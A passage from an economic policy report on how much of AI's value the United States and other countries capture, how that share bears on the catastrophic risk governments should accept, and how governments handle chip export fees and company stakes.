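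*AI's Economic Winners*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain most from AI just because they lead in building it. It cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in late 2025, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

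The cross-country models support this view. Filippucci and colleagues estimated that if every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, AI would add 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth even in the countries that gain least, instead of 0.1. In their simulations, a country that adopts no AI while all others do gets cheaper imports, but its exporters lose business to more productive rivals, so its income may hardly rise.

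For a large economy, small differences in AI adoption are worth more than a successful AI developer. If better adoption added 0.1 percentage points a year to American growth for ten years, annual GDP would end up about 1% higher, which is $330 billion at the economy's present size. That is nearly five times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales, most of which went to costs.

But the ranking of 24th may make American adoption look weaker than it is. Microsoft counted everyone who used AI at all, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Americans paid for about two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, which suggests heavy use by businesses. Mallaby points out in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, a CFR podcast with Patterson, that a programmer may write twice as much code while the company speeds up by only a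 tenth, because managers still approve the work at the old pace. A country where companies can reorganize quickly may therefore gain more from each user, and American labour law makes reorganizing easier than European law does.

Supporters of hosting reply that home customers get the best models sooner and more cheaply. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year, a country that is always four months behind would have an income about 0.17% lower than with immediate access, or about $55 billion a year for an economy the size of America's. But foreigners can usually buy the same models at the same time, as Claude's many users abroad show, so home customers get earlier access only when a developer or its government holds a model back from foreign customers. There is also little public evidence that Americans pay less. Nearby data centres can make a model respond faster, but an American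 company can build those in Norway without moving its headquarters.

A country can both host AI developers and adopt AI, and a developer's staff may teach their skills to other local companies. But if a government has to choose where to spend its next billion dollars, the evidence favours adoption, unless the government fears losing access to foreign models.

China probably keeps well over half of the gain from its own closed models, because most of their customers and many of their owners are Chinese, but a smaller share of the gain from its open-weight models. American models received 93% of visits to the websites of major American and Chinese language models in August 2025, according to RAND research cited by CFR, though this figure excludes people who run Chinese models on their own computers. Forecasts differ on how much China will gain from using AI. Cerutti and colleagues expect it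 to gain less than the advanced economies because manufacturing jobs are less exposed to AI. Filippucci and colleagues expect China and India to gain nearly as much as the United States, at 0.4 to 1 percentage points a year, but they assume rapid adoption in both countries. China's government is pushing for rapid adoption because the country's workforce is shrinking.

Britain keeps very little of the gain from the models that Google DeepMind builds in London. If British users receive 4% of users' surplus, British shareholders and the government 3% of the profit, and London researchers 2 units of rent, Britain would keep about 5 units in 100 on the middle case's other assumptions. Britain could gain much more from using AI. Finance, information technology and other services highly exposed to AI make up about 40% of its exports, and Filippucci and colleagues place the country near the top of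 their range. Those exports would suffer if British companies adopted AI more slowly than their foreign rivals.

### Could the American share rise?

The next table applies five possible changes to the middle case. It excludes any effect on suppliers and assumes that a third of developers' profit comes from foreign sales.

| Change | Worldwide gain | American gain | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
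| None (middle case) | 100 | 49.8 | 50% |
| Developers gain market power and take 20 units from users | 100 | 56.6 | 57% |
| Developers withhold models and halve foreign use | 77 | 48.2 | 62% |
| Competition moves 10 units from developers to users | 100 | 46.5 | 46% |
| Foreign use doubles | 145 | 53.1 | 37% |
| Foreign governments take 10% of foreign sales | 100 | 48.5 | 49% |

Growing use abroad seems the most likely of these changes. Microsoft estimated that only about 16% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in late 2025, so developers have far more potential new users abroad than at home. The American share will therefore probably fall over the next few years even as the United States gains more in dollars, though several developments could reverse that decline.

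**Fewer suppliers.** Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so a large developer can spread its training costs over more customers than a small one can. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that this could leave the market to a few companies, even though competition among the leaders has been fierce. Most newcomers are already shut out by the sums involved. In *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) reported commitments that few companies could finance. Yet even a shift of 20 units from users to developers would raise the American share by only 7 points, because some of the users paying higher prices would be American. Some customers would also stop using AI if it cost more, which would reduce the worldwide gain, but the table does not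 include this effect.

**Withheld models.** Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of concern about cyberattacks, according to CFR. If developers routinely kept their best models for American customers, the American share would rise mainly because foreigners would gain less. Cerutti and colleagues simulated a milder version in which access to AI technology halves in low-income countries and emerging economies other than China. GDP there is about 1 percentage point lower than with full access, while American GDP hardly changes. On those figures, the American share of the worldwide gain rises from 32% to about 34%.

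**AI that speeds up its maker's research.** A developer whose models help to build better models might extend its lead over rivals well beyond four months. As a rough estimate from Nordhaus's formula, a developer that captures half of a model's benefit at first keeps 1.1% of the benefit over the model's lifetime if its advantage lasts four months on average, 3.3% if it lasts a year and 21% if it lasts ten years. The developer would therefore need a lead of many years to keep a much larger share, and its rivals can also use AI to speed up their research.

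**Income moving from labour to capital.** Franzen reports that Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators that can work on assignments for weeks. Suppose a German insurer replaces staff who are paid $1 million with Claude, for which it pays $300,000, and Claude costs Anthropic $150,000 to provide. The insurer saves $700,000 and Anthropic makes $150,000, of which the United States keeps about $120,000. If the staff find equally good jobs, the American share of the worldwide gain is 14%. If their new jobs pay $200,000 less in total, the worldwide gain shrinks and the American share rises to 18%, although the United States still keeps about $120,000.

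Poorer countries could lose more. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could undermine development strategies that depend on cheap labour. American companies would profit if they used AI for such work instead, though part of the profit would go to foreign shareholders.

Foreign governments can take back part of the developers' profit. Wossnig finds that ordinary corporate taxes mostly do not tax the fees a country pays to foreign AI owners, but that a tax on domestic sales or on payments abroad can. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the token, argues that rich countries with chips and developers will benefit most from their power to tax, and that others will fall behind. Both can be right, since a poor country may have few domestic sales to tax.

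At the rates now under discussion, foreign taxes on AI sales would take a modest share of a developer's profit. If a developer makes a 25% profit margin and a third of its sales are abroad, a 3% tax on foreign sales takes about 4% of its profit, and a 10% tax takes about 13%. The developer may also pass part of the tax on to foreign users by raising its prices abroad. The United States could also retaliate, a threat that led Canada to drop its digital services tax.

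Foreign governments can also steer customers away from American models. In early 2026, France announced that it would replace some American software in government offices with French alternatives, according to CFR. A government that does this with AI gives up some quality or pays more, unless the local model is just as good. Customers can switch models quickly. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese models' share of visits rose 10 percentage points to 13% in two months, then settled at about 6%.

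## Should a country that captures less accept less risk?

A government that considers only its own residents' welfare should accept less risk from AI if those residents gain less from it. Even so, it may accept far more risk than is good for the world, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm live in other countries. It would also lose only part of its gain from AI if it gave up its own developers, but stopping them may do little for its safety if developers in other countries continue.

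No published study appears to link the share of AI's value a country captures to the risk it should accept, so the argument below is this report's own inference. The closest research is on how the winner's prize affects the risks taken in races between companies or between two rival powers.

### A simple risk threshold

Suppose a project to build more capable AI would bring the world a benefit *B*, but has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that does harm *H*. A country receives a share *s* of the benefit and would suffer a share *d* of the harm. It gains *sB* and expects to lose *pdH*, so the highest probability at which the project still looks worthwhile is

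**country's risk threshold = (*s*/*d*) × (*B*/*H*)**

The world receives all the benefit and suffers all the harm, so its threshold is *B*/*H*. A country therefore tolerates more risk than the world does whenever its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm.

Suppose the benefit is 100 units and the harm is 10,000, which puts the world's threshold at 1%. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would suffer 400 units of harm if every life counts equally. If it receives 45 units of benefit, it breaks even at a probability of 45/400, or about 11%. The rest of the world receives 55 units of benefit and would suffer 9,600 of harm, so its threshold is about 0.6%. At any probability between 0.6% and 11%, Americans would want the project and the rest of the world would not.

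The next table shows the American threshold as a multiple of the world's. The capture shares of 27%, 50% and 67% are the low, middle and high estimates from the previous section, and 22.5% is half of 45%.

| Capture share | Harm divided by population (*d* = 4%) | Harm divided by output (*d* = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 16.8 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| 27% | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| 22.5% | 5.6 | 0.9 |

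Halving the capture share always halves the country's risk threshold. After that halving, the country still tolerates 5.6 times as much risk as the world if harm is distributed by population, but it becomes slightly more cautious than the world if harm is distributed by output.

The formula assumes that the benefit arrives even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe destroyed the benefit too, the American threshold in the example would fall from 11.3% to 10.1%. The formula also assumes that a catastrophe harms every country in the same proportion, although a failure that began in American data centres might hit Americans hardest. Counting future generations would make *H* much larger and lower both thresholds, but the ratio between the thresholds would stay the same unless future generations' share of the harm differed from that of people alive today. The formula also values each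 unit of benefit equally, however rich the recipient.

### Whose losses count?

The choice of *d* is partly moral. Dividing the harm among countries by population treats every death as equally bad. Dividing it by output treats the harm as lost income, or as what people would pay to avoid it, which rises with income. One American death then counts as much as about eight deaths elsewhere.

Few people would defend that as a moral principle, but it is consistent with the capture share, which measures gains in dollars. The 11-fold figure is inconsistent because it counts benefits in dollars and harm in lives. Counting people equally on both sides would lower both *s* and *d*. The low estimate of 27%, which weights consumers equally wherever they live, comes closest to this and gives a threshold 6.8 times the world's. Counting dollars on both sides, with the middle estimate of 50%, gives a threshold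 twice the world's. The United States would accept too much risk by either method.

Most governments also give some weight to people abroad. If a government values a gain or loss abroad at *w* times the same gain or loss at home, its threshold becomes

**[*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)] / [*d* + *w*(1 − *d*)] × (*B*/*H*)**

With *s* at 45% and *d* at 4%, giving foreigners even one-tenth weight cuts the multiple from 11.3 to 3.7. This reduces the bias more than halving the capture share would.

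China has about 17% of both the world's population and its output, so its threshold is almost the same by either measure. If it kept 60% of the gain from a closed Chinese model, its threshold would be about 3.5 times the world's. Britain might keep only 5% of the gain from Google DeepMind's models, but it has less than 1% of the world's people, so its threshold would be about six times the world's by population, or one and a half times by output. A small country can capture little of the gain and still tolerate too much risk, because it would suffer so little of the worldwide harm.

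### When a smaller share is a larger gain

If competition moves profit from a country's developers to foreign users, the country receives less and should accept less risk. But if foreigners start using AI more, the country's share can fall even as its gain grows.

In the 100-unit example, another 100 units of user surplus raised the host country's gain to 80.25 units. If the possible harm is still 10,000 units, the American threshold by population rises from 11% to 20%, and the world's from 1% to 2%. Growing use abroad brings the two thresholds slightly closer in relative terms but gives the host country more reason to take the risk.

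Moving benefits between countries doesn't change *B* or *H*, so it gives the world as a whole no reason to accept more or less risk. The capture share matters because national governments can stop a project and may weigh only their own country's gains and losses.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A benefit twice as large is not usually worth twice the risk, because extra income matters less to people who are already rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built two models around this point. The first supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year but also brings a yearly probability *δ* of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

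***g*/*δ* > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption**

The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, so the right-hand side is now about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the left-hand side is 10. People should then use AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

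How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), people should use the AI for 40 years, raising their consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster. If Jones's measure of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5 and they should not use the AI at all.

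Jones did not divide the benefits among countries, but the rule is easy to apply to a single country. A country that gained only 5% growth for the same 1% yearly risk would also have a ratio of 5, so it should stop immediately. So under log utility, halving a country's benefit can change the best decision from 40 years of AI to none.

In the second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. Jones calculated the highest risk worth taking, both with and without an improvement in health that halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table also shows the formula's results for a country that receives only half of the extra growth and so grows 6% a year.

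| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 6% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | 6% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35.0% | 21.6% | 57.2% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.7% | 29.0% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.3% |

A country that captures less should accept less risk, but the reduction is smaller than the simple threshold formula implies. At a risk aversion of 2, halving the extra growth lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 3.7%, whereas the formula would halve it. The difference arises because the second half of the benefit is worth less than the first. At the same risk aversion, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

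Longer lives justify much larger risks because their value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra consumption does. If AI halves the death rate, the amount of extra growth hardly affects how much risk is worth taking. A country can get most of that health benefit by buying medicines, wherever the AI that helped invent them was built. So the strongest reason to take a large risk has little to do with owning AI developers or taxing their profits.

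Jones's calculation counts the welfare of present and future people, with less weight on the distant future. Population size cancels out because the same people enjoy the growth and bear the risk, which corresponds to *s* = *d* in the threshold formula. The model therefore describes how much risk the world should accept if everyone shared the benefit, not how much a country should accept if it receives half the benefit.

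It also uses American values of life, and people elsewhere might choose differently. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times her yearly consumption. By that formula, she should use an AI that brings 10% growth if the yearly risk is below 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. But this holds only if she receives the 10% growth herself. If most of the gain went to the host country, she would bear the risk without the income that might justify it.

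*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for independent assessors to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for 18 months would have a total risk of about 16%. That is more than three times Jones's 4.9% cutoff, but well below the 29% he finds acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

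### How much should a country spend on safety?

Governments can also reduce a risk without giving up the project. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of national income should go towards making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

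The right amount to spend depends on three things:

**safety spending ÷ consumption = effect of spending on the risk × size of the risk × value of remaining life**

The first term is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01 for this term, a risk of 1%, and a value of remaining life equal to 180 years of consumption. Their product is 0.018, which implies spending about 1.8% of income.

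Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. It assumes that the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%, that spending could eliminate half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable part, the figure falls to 7.2%.

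Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The justified level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1%, or about $330 billion a year for the United States, in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These results count only people alive today and use American estimates of the value of a life. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population would raise the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. The model has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the possibility that each country waits for others to pay.

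The calculation does not include the capture share. A country that earned nothing from AI would still lose its residents' lives in a catastrophe, so it would have just as much reason to pay for safety. But it might get less for its money, because the host government is the one that can inspect developers and require them to use safety researchers' findings. A low capture share is therefore a reason to accept less risk, but not a reason to spend less on reducing it.

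### Stopping the project or giving up the developers

A government considering restraint can usually decide only whether its own companies build advanced AI, not whether anyone does. In the 100-unit example, the host country would lose all 45.25 units if nobody built the AI. If a foreign developer built it and sold it on the same terms, the country would lose only its gain from hosting, which is at most 20.75 units.

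The smaller loss makes restraint cheaper, but restraint also buys less safety if other developers continue. Let *r* be the part of the total risk that disappears when the host country stops. Stopping alone is then worthwhile if

***p* > gain from hosting / (*r* × *d* × *H*)**

The table applies this to the earlier illustration, with possible harm of 10,000 units.

| Part of the risk that disappears | Stop above this risk, by population | Stop above this risk, by output |
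|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 46% | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| 27% | 19.2% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 51.9% | 8.3% |

Hosting AI developers accounts for 46% of the host country's total gain from AI. If those developers were the only source of danger, giving them up would therefore be worthwhile at less than half the risk needed to justify stopping AI everywhere. If giving them up removed only 46% of the risk, the two thresholds would be the same. If it removed less than that, the country should be less willing to stop alone than to stop together with everyone else.

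Under the middle estimate of the American share, the gain from hosting is about 10 units plus researchers' rents, which could nearly halve the thresholds in the table. But the 20.75 units exclude military advantage and protection against a foreign supplier that might raise prices or cut off access. A government that fears losing access will value hosting more, and may then refuse to stop even at a high risk.

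### What does one country's restraint achieve?

The 27% in the table comes from a model of companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In the model, three AI developers each devote half of their computing power to research and together create a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint profits would reduce the risk to 6%. If one developer adopted the same slow pace alone, its rivals would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would then fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

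The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, and the three developers are in the same country, so 27% only illustrates what one country could achieve. A country that hosted most of the leading developers might remove far more of the risk by stopping them.

Restraint can even increase the risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Some rules, including a monthly risk ceiling, made the leader's own developers safer but raised the worldwide risk. They slowed the leader late in development, when its models were already powerful, and gave the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous models.

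A government may also want its developers to go first because it believes they are more careful than their rivals. Tan (2025) calls this motive the "saviour premium" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a domestic project has a 10% chance of catastrophe and the foreign project that would replace it has a 12% chance, stopping the domestic project raises the risk by 2 percentage points. The motive grows with the possible harm and does not depend on how much the country earns. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, but at least one must be wrong.

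Tan's main argument is that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on a race. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whichever deploys it. A player that expects its rival to go ahead therefore faces the same danger either way, so only the prize affects its choice between leading and following.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of working safely and costs 10 to deploy, and a disaster would cost each player 100. By Tan's formulas, each player would rather deploy first than follow if a successful AI is worth more than 11. But the first player to deploy expects a net loss unless a successful AI is worth more than 22, and the two players together expect a net loss unless it is worth more than 33. If it is worth between 11 and 33, each player races towards a result that it expects to be worse than having no AI.

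This result assumes that waiting does not prevent the disaster, which amounts to setting *r* at zero. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting each company see whether its rival has stopped and respond. When the danger is low compared with the profit from better technology, both companies keep going whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh add that the model may also describe countries. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related model in which a moderate danger allows two stable outcomes, with both companies either racing or holding back. A greater danger makes restraint more likely.

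Tan's conclusion that more harm never deters a race is therefore too general. It fits a final sprint between rivals who cannot see or trust each other, but fits less well when one country leads by several months and others would notice if it stopped.

### Does fast imitation make restraint easier?

Followers have recently matched leading models within months. This reduces the money a country earns from being first, so it should also reduce the cost of stopping.

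The race models support that part of the argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models developers who can give up safety to gain speed. Gan cites it for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In Gan's own model of three developers, the prize for winning makes up half of what they stand to gain. Reducing it to a quarter leads them to cut research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power. The risk then falls from 75% to 49%, a large improvement but still about eight times the risk under a common rule.

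Sharing the prize has a similar effect in Tan's model. In the example above, if the loser received a third of the value of a successful AI, neither player would want to go first until that value exceeded 33, which is also the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players combined. Imitation shares some of the prize automatically. A "windfall clause", under which the winner promises to give away part of very large profits, would also share it.

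Capturing less of the value doesn't always lead a country to a sensible decision, however. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. They found that above a certain market size, the companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed, partly to avoid being left behind. A government that fears a rival's military power could race for the same reason, even if AI brought in no profit.

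Imitation also brings rivals closer, so one country reduces the risk less by stopping. Suppose fast copying halves the gain from hosting, from 20.75 units to about 10.4, but also halves the part of the risk that stopping removes, from 27% to 13.5%. The two changes cancel out, so the country should still stop alone only if the risk is above 19% by population or 3% by output.

A rival that learns mainly from the leader's models and published research will slow down when the leader pauses, because it soon has nothing new to learn. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader in this way. It starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Export controls on chips could therefore make a pause safer for the leader. Rules against distillation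 would slow the follower during a race, but they would also make it less dependent on the leader's progress.

A leading country may thus lose much less from a temporary pause than from giving up its developers for good. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the leading country is four to eight months ahead and could pause for about a year before its closest rival caught up. Pausing would delay some profit and some benefits to users, but the country could keep most of its gain from hosting developers if it used the time to make its models safer and then resumed.

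### Why stopping together is different

Lower catastrophic risk is a global public good: everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped provide it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave restraint in AI development to others. One country can provide some global public goods alone, such as by deflecting an asteroid. Restraint in AI is harder because a single country that continues can still cause the catastrophe.

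An agreement can make restraint worthwhile for a country that would not stop alone. The example here assumes a 15% risk, with harm divided by population. If the United States stopped alone and removed 27% of the risk, it would avoid about 16 units of expected harm but give up 20.75 units of benefit. If every country stopped, it would give up more benefit, 45.25 units, because its residents could no longer buy the AI from anyone, but it would avoid 60 units of expected harm.

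The rest of the world would gain even more from stopping. At a 15% risk, it would avoid 1,440 units of expected harm and give up 54.75 units of benefit. At a 5% risk, the United States would prefer to continue, because joining the agreement would spare it only 20 units of harm and leave it about 25 units worse off overall. Other countries would avoid 480 units of harm, so they could compensate the United States for its loss and still be far better off. Persuading them to share the payments would be difficult, because each would prefer the others to pay.

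Even a country that wants an agreement may be tempted to cheat. According to Gan, the economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply without an outside enforcer. Broad cooperation is possible, since nearly every country took part in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. But a country could gain much more from a secret AI project than from secretly making those chemicals.

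Gan's model of two countries applies the same test to a pause in AI development. Both countries can gain from a pause, but it lasts only if the inspections needed to deter cheating cost each country no more than that country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up ever faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for almost 19 months, or nearly 32 if inspections cost half as much. If they cost twice as much, it cannot hold even at the start.

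## Do governments act on the share their country captures?

The American government does not appear to weigh AI's gains and risks the way the threshold model supposes. Its published economic case measures how far ahead the United States is, with little attention to who ends up with the money. When officials notice value going abroad, they usually try to keep more of it, and they show little sign of becoming more cautious.

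### What the White House expects to gain

The White House Council of Economic Advisers sets out the official case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries grew much richer than the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI could do the same for the countries that lead in it, and clearly expects the United States to be one of them.

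They don't make their own estimate of what AI will add to American income, but list nine earlier studies, some of which cover the whole world. Those estimates range from 0.9% to 45% of GDP after ten years. For an economy the size of America's, that is about $300 billion to $15 trillion a year.

In the simple threshold formula, acceptable risk rises in proportion to the benefit. A government that believed the highest estimate of the gain would accept 50 times as much risk as one that believed the lowest. Raising the country's share of the gain from the low estimate of 27% to the high estimate of 67% increases acceptable risk only 2.5-fold. The 50-fold difference is exaggerated because extra income is worth less to people who are already rich, but beliefs about the size of the gain probably still matter more than the country's share of it.

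The Council leans towards the higher estimates. It argues that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, which seems to rule out the lowest few studies. But the investment figure doesn't rule them out, because building data centres raises GDP while the building lasts, whereas the low estimates, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.9% to 1.6%, concern the size of the economy after ten years. Much of the equipment also came from abroad, and after subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for technology investment's contribution to GDP growth in the same two quarters average about 0.45 percentage points.

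Most of the Council's measures concern investment, model performance and the number of users. For example, private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, and American developers had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems. These figures show who is building AI, but a country could lead on both while users elsewhere got most of the benefit.

The Council reports that the United States accounted for only 19% of traffic to ChatGPT's website in November 2025, close to its one-fifth share of Claude's consumer use. This supports the earlier assumption that about 80% of use is abroad, although website traffic excludes app use. The Council cites the figure as evidence that use is widespread, but does not discuss what it means for American income.

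The European Union also promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. If Nvidia supplied them all at its recent operating margin of 67%, it would earn about $27 billion, of which American shareholders and the US government would keep about $20 billion. That would be a one-time gain of 0.06% of US GDP, and less if European companies would have bought the chips anyway.

Elsewhere the administration treats as successes some things that can lower the American share. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its April 2026 economic report, welcomes falling prices per token because they spread the use of AI. It also welcomes trillions of dollars in promised foreign investment. Both may well be good for the country, but cheaper tokens also help foreign customers, and foreign investors expect part of the profits. The chapter doesn't mention these effects, as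 a government trying to maximize its capture share would.

### Who gains inside the country

A policy that barely affects a country's economy can matter a great deal to one company. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. That is more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales at their current pace. At the company's usual margin, the profit would be about $67 billion, or 0.2% of American GDP. Huang lobbied for months before Washington eased its rules on sales to China in January 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

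Nvidia's share price gives some idea of how much one decision can be worth. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November over extramarital affairs and that the board brought him back on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reported that Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion that day, although this did not fully reverse the losses since his departure.

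Most of that went to a minority of households. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest tenth of American households held about 87% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held about 1%. If American households owned two-thirds of Nvidia in those proportions, the richest tenth would have gained about $43,000 per household on paper, and the poorer half about $100. Many voters therefore have little direct financial stake in AI share prices, although some could lose their jobs in a crash.

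Officials can be shareholders too. President Trump, who had pressed for Huang's return, owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, and the day's rise may have added as much as $17 million to his wealth. A White House spokesperson told reporters that outside institutions manage his portfolio and that he cannot direct them. Some state governments also have a large stake, especially California, which relies on tax from the stock that technology companies pay their employees.

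The industry spends heavily on politics, but the sums are small beside these gains. Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million, about one eight-thousandth of what Nvidia's shareholders gained in a day. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies don't all want the same policies, however. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards.

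Governments can also put security ahead of income. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Washington barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely on 16 November 2026, and the investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue over the next year.

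### A government cut of chip sales to China

The most direct American attempt to keep more of AI's value has been to charge chipmakers for permission to export. In 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain less advanced chips to China. Late that year, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 for a 25% cut. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Trump had first asked for 50%, that he himself had suggested 15%, and that he accepted Trump's decision on 25%.

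The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects 25% on Nvidia's chips bound for China as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays the tariff before shipping them to China. A January 2026 rule lets officials judge each export application separately, subject to security conditions.

By 11 May 2026, officials had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). But in July an American official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

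Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Taiwanese news report *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！* (黃, 2026). On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, the company said it had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter, though his return could change that.

A 25% cut of $2.4 billion is $600 million. The US gain depends on who paid. If Chinese customers paid through higher prices, the United States gained the full $600 million. If Nvidia paid out of its profit, most of the money would have stayed in the country anyway, as tax or as income for American shareholders. The national gain was then only about $150 million, because foreign shareholders would have received about a quarter of the $600 million.

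The cut could bring in much more. If Chinese customers bought $100 billion of chips a year and the government took 25%, it would collect $25 billion, nearly as much as Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together paid in federal tax in their latest financial years. Huang said Nvidia would pay the same fee on its more advanced Blackwell chips if the government asked. The fee gives Washington a financial reason to approve sales, because it would earn more as its main rival bought more computing power, even though those sales might shorten the American lead. The security conditions may limit who gets the chips, but the fee doesn't make the models built with them safer.

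China's government is also trying to keep more value at home. It has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, and around 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers down, although that was not their purpose.

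### Government stakes and public wealth funds

The Trump administration also held stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best-known is the chip maker Intel, which in August 2025 gave the government 9.9% of its stock and rights to buy more, in return for federal grants that had originally come without that condition. A government lawyer warned Intel not to think of the deal as a negotiation, according to board documents from a shareholder lawsuit described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026).

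The US government may take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump said in early December that he had thought about it, and White House officials called the idea serious, though he had not yet raised it with the company.

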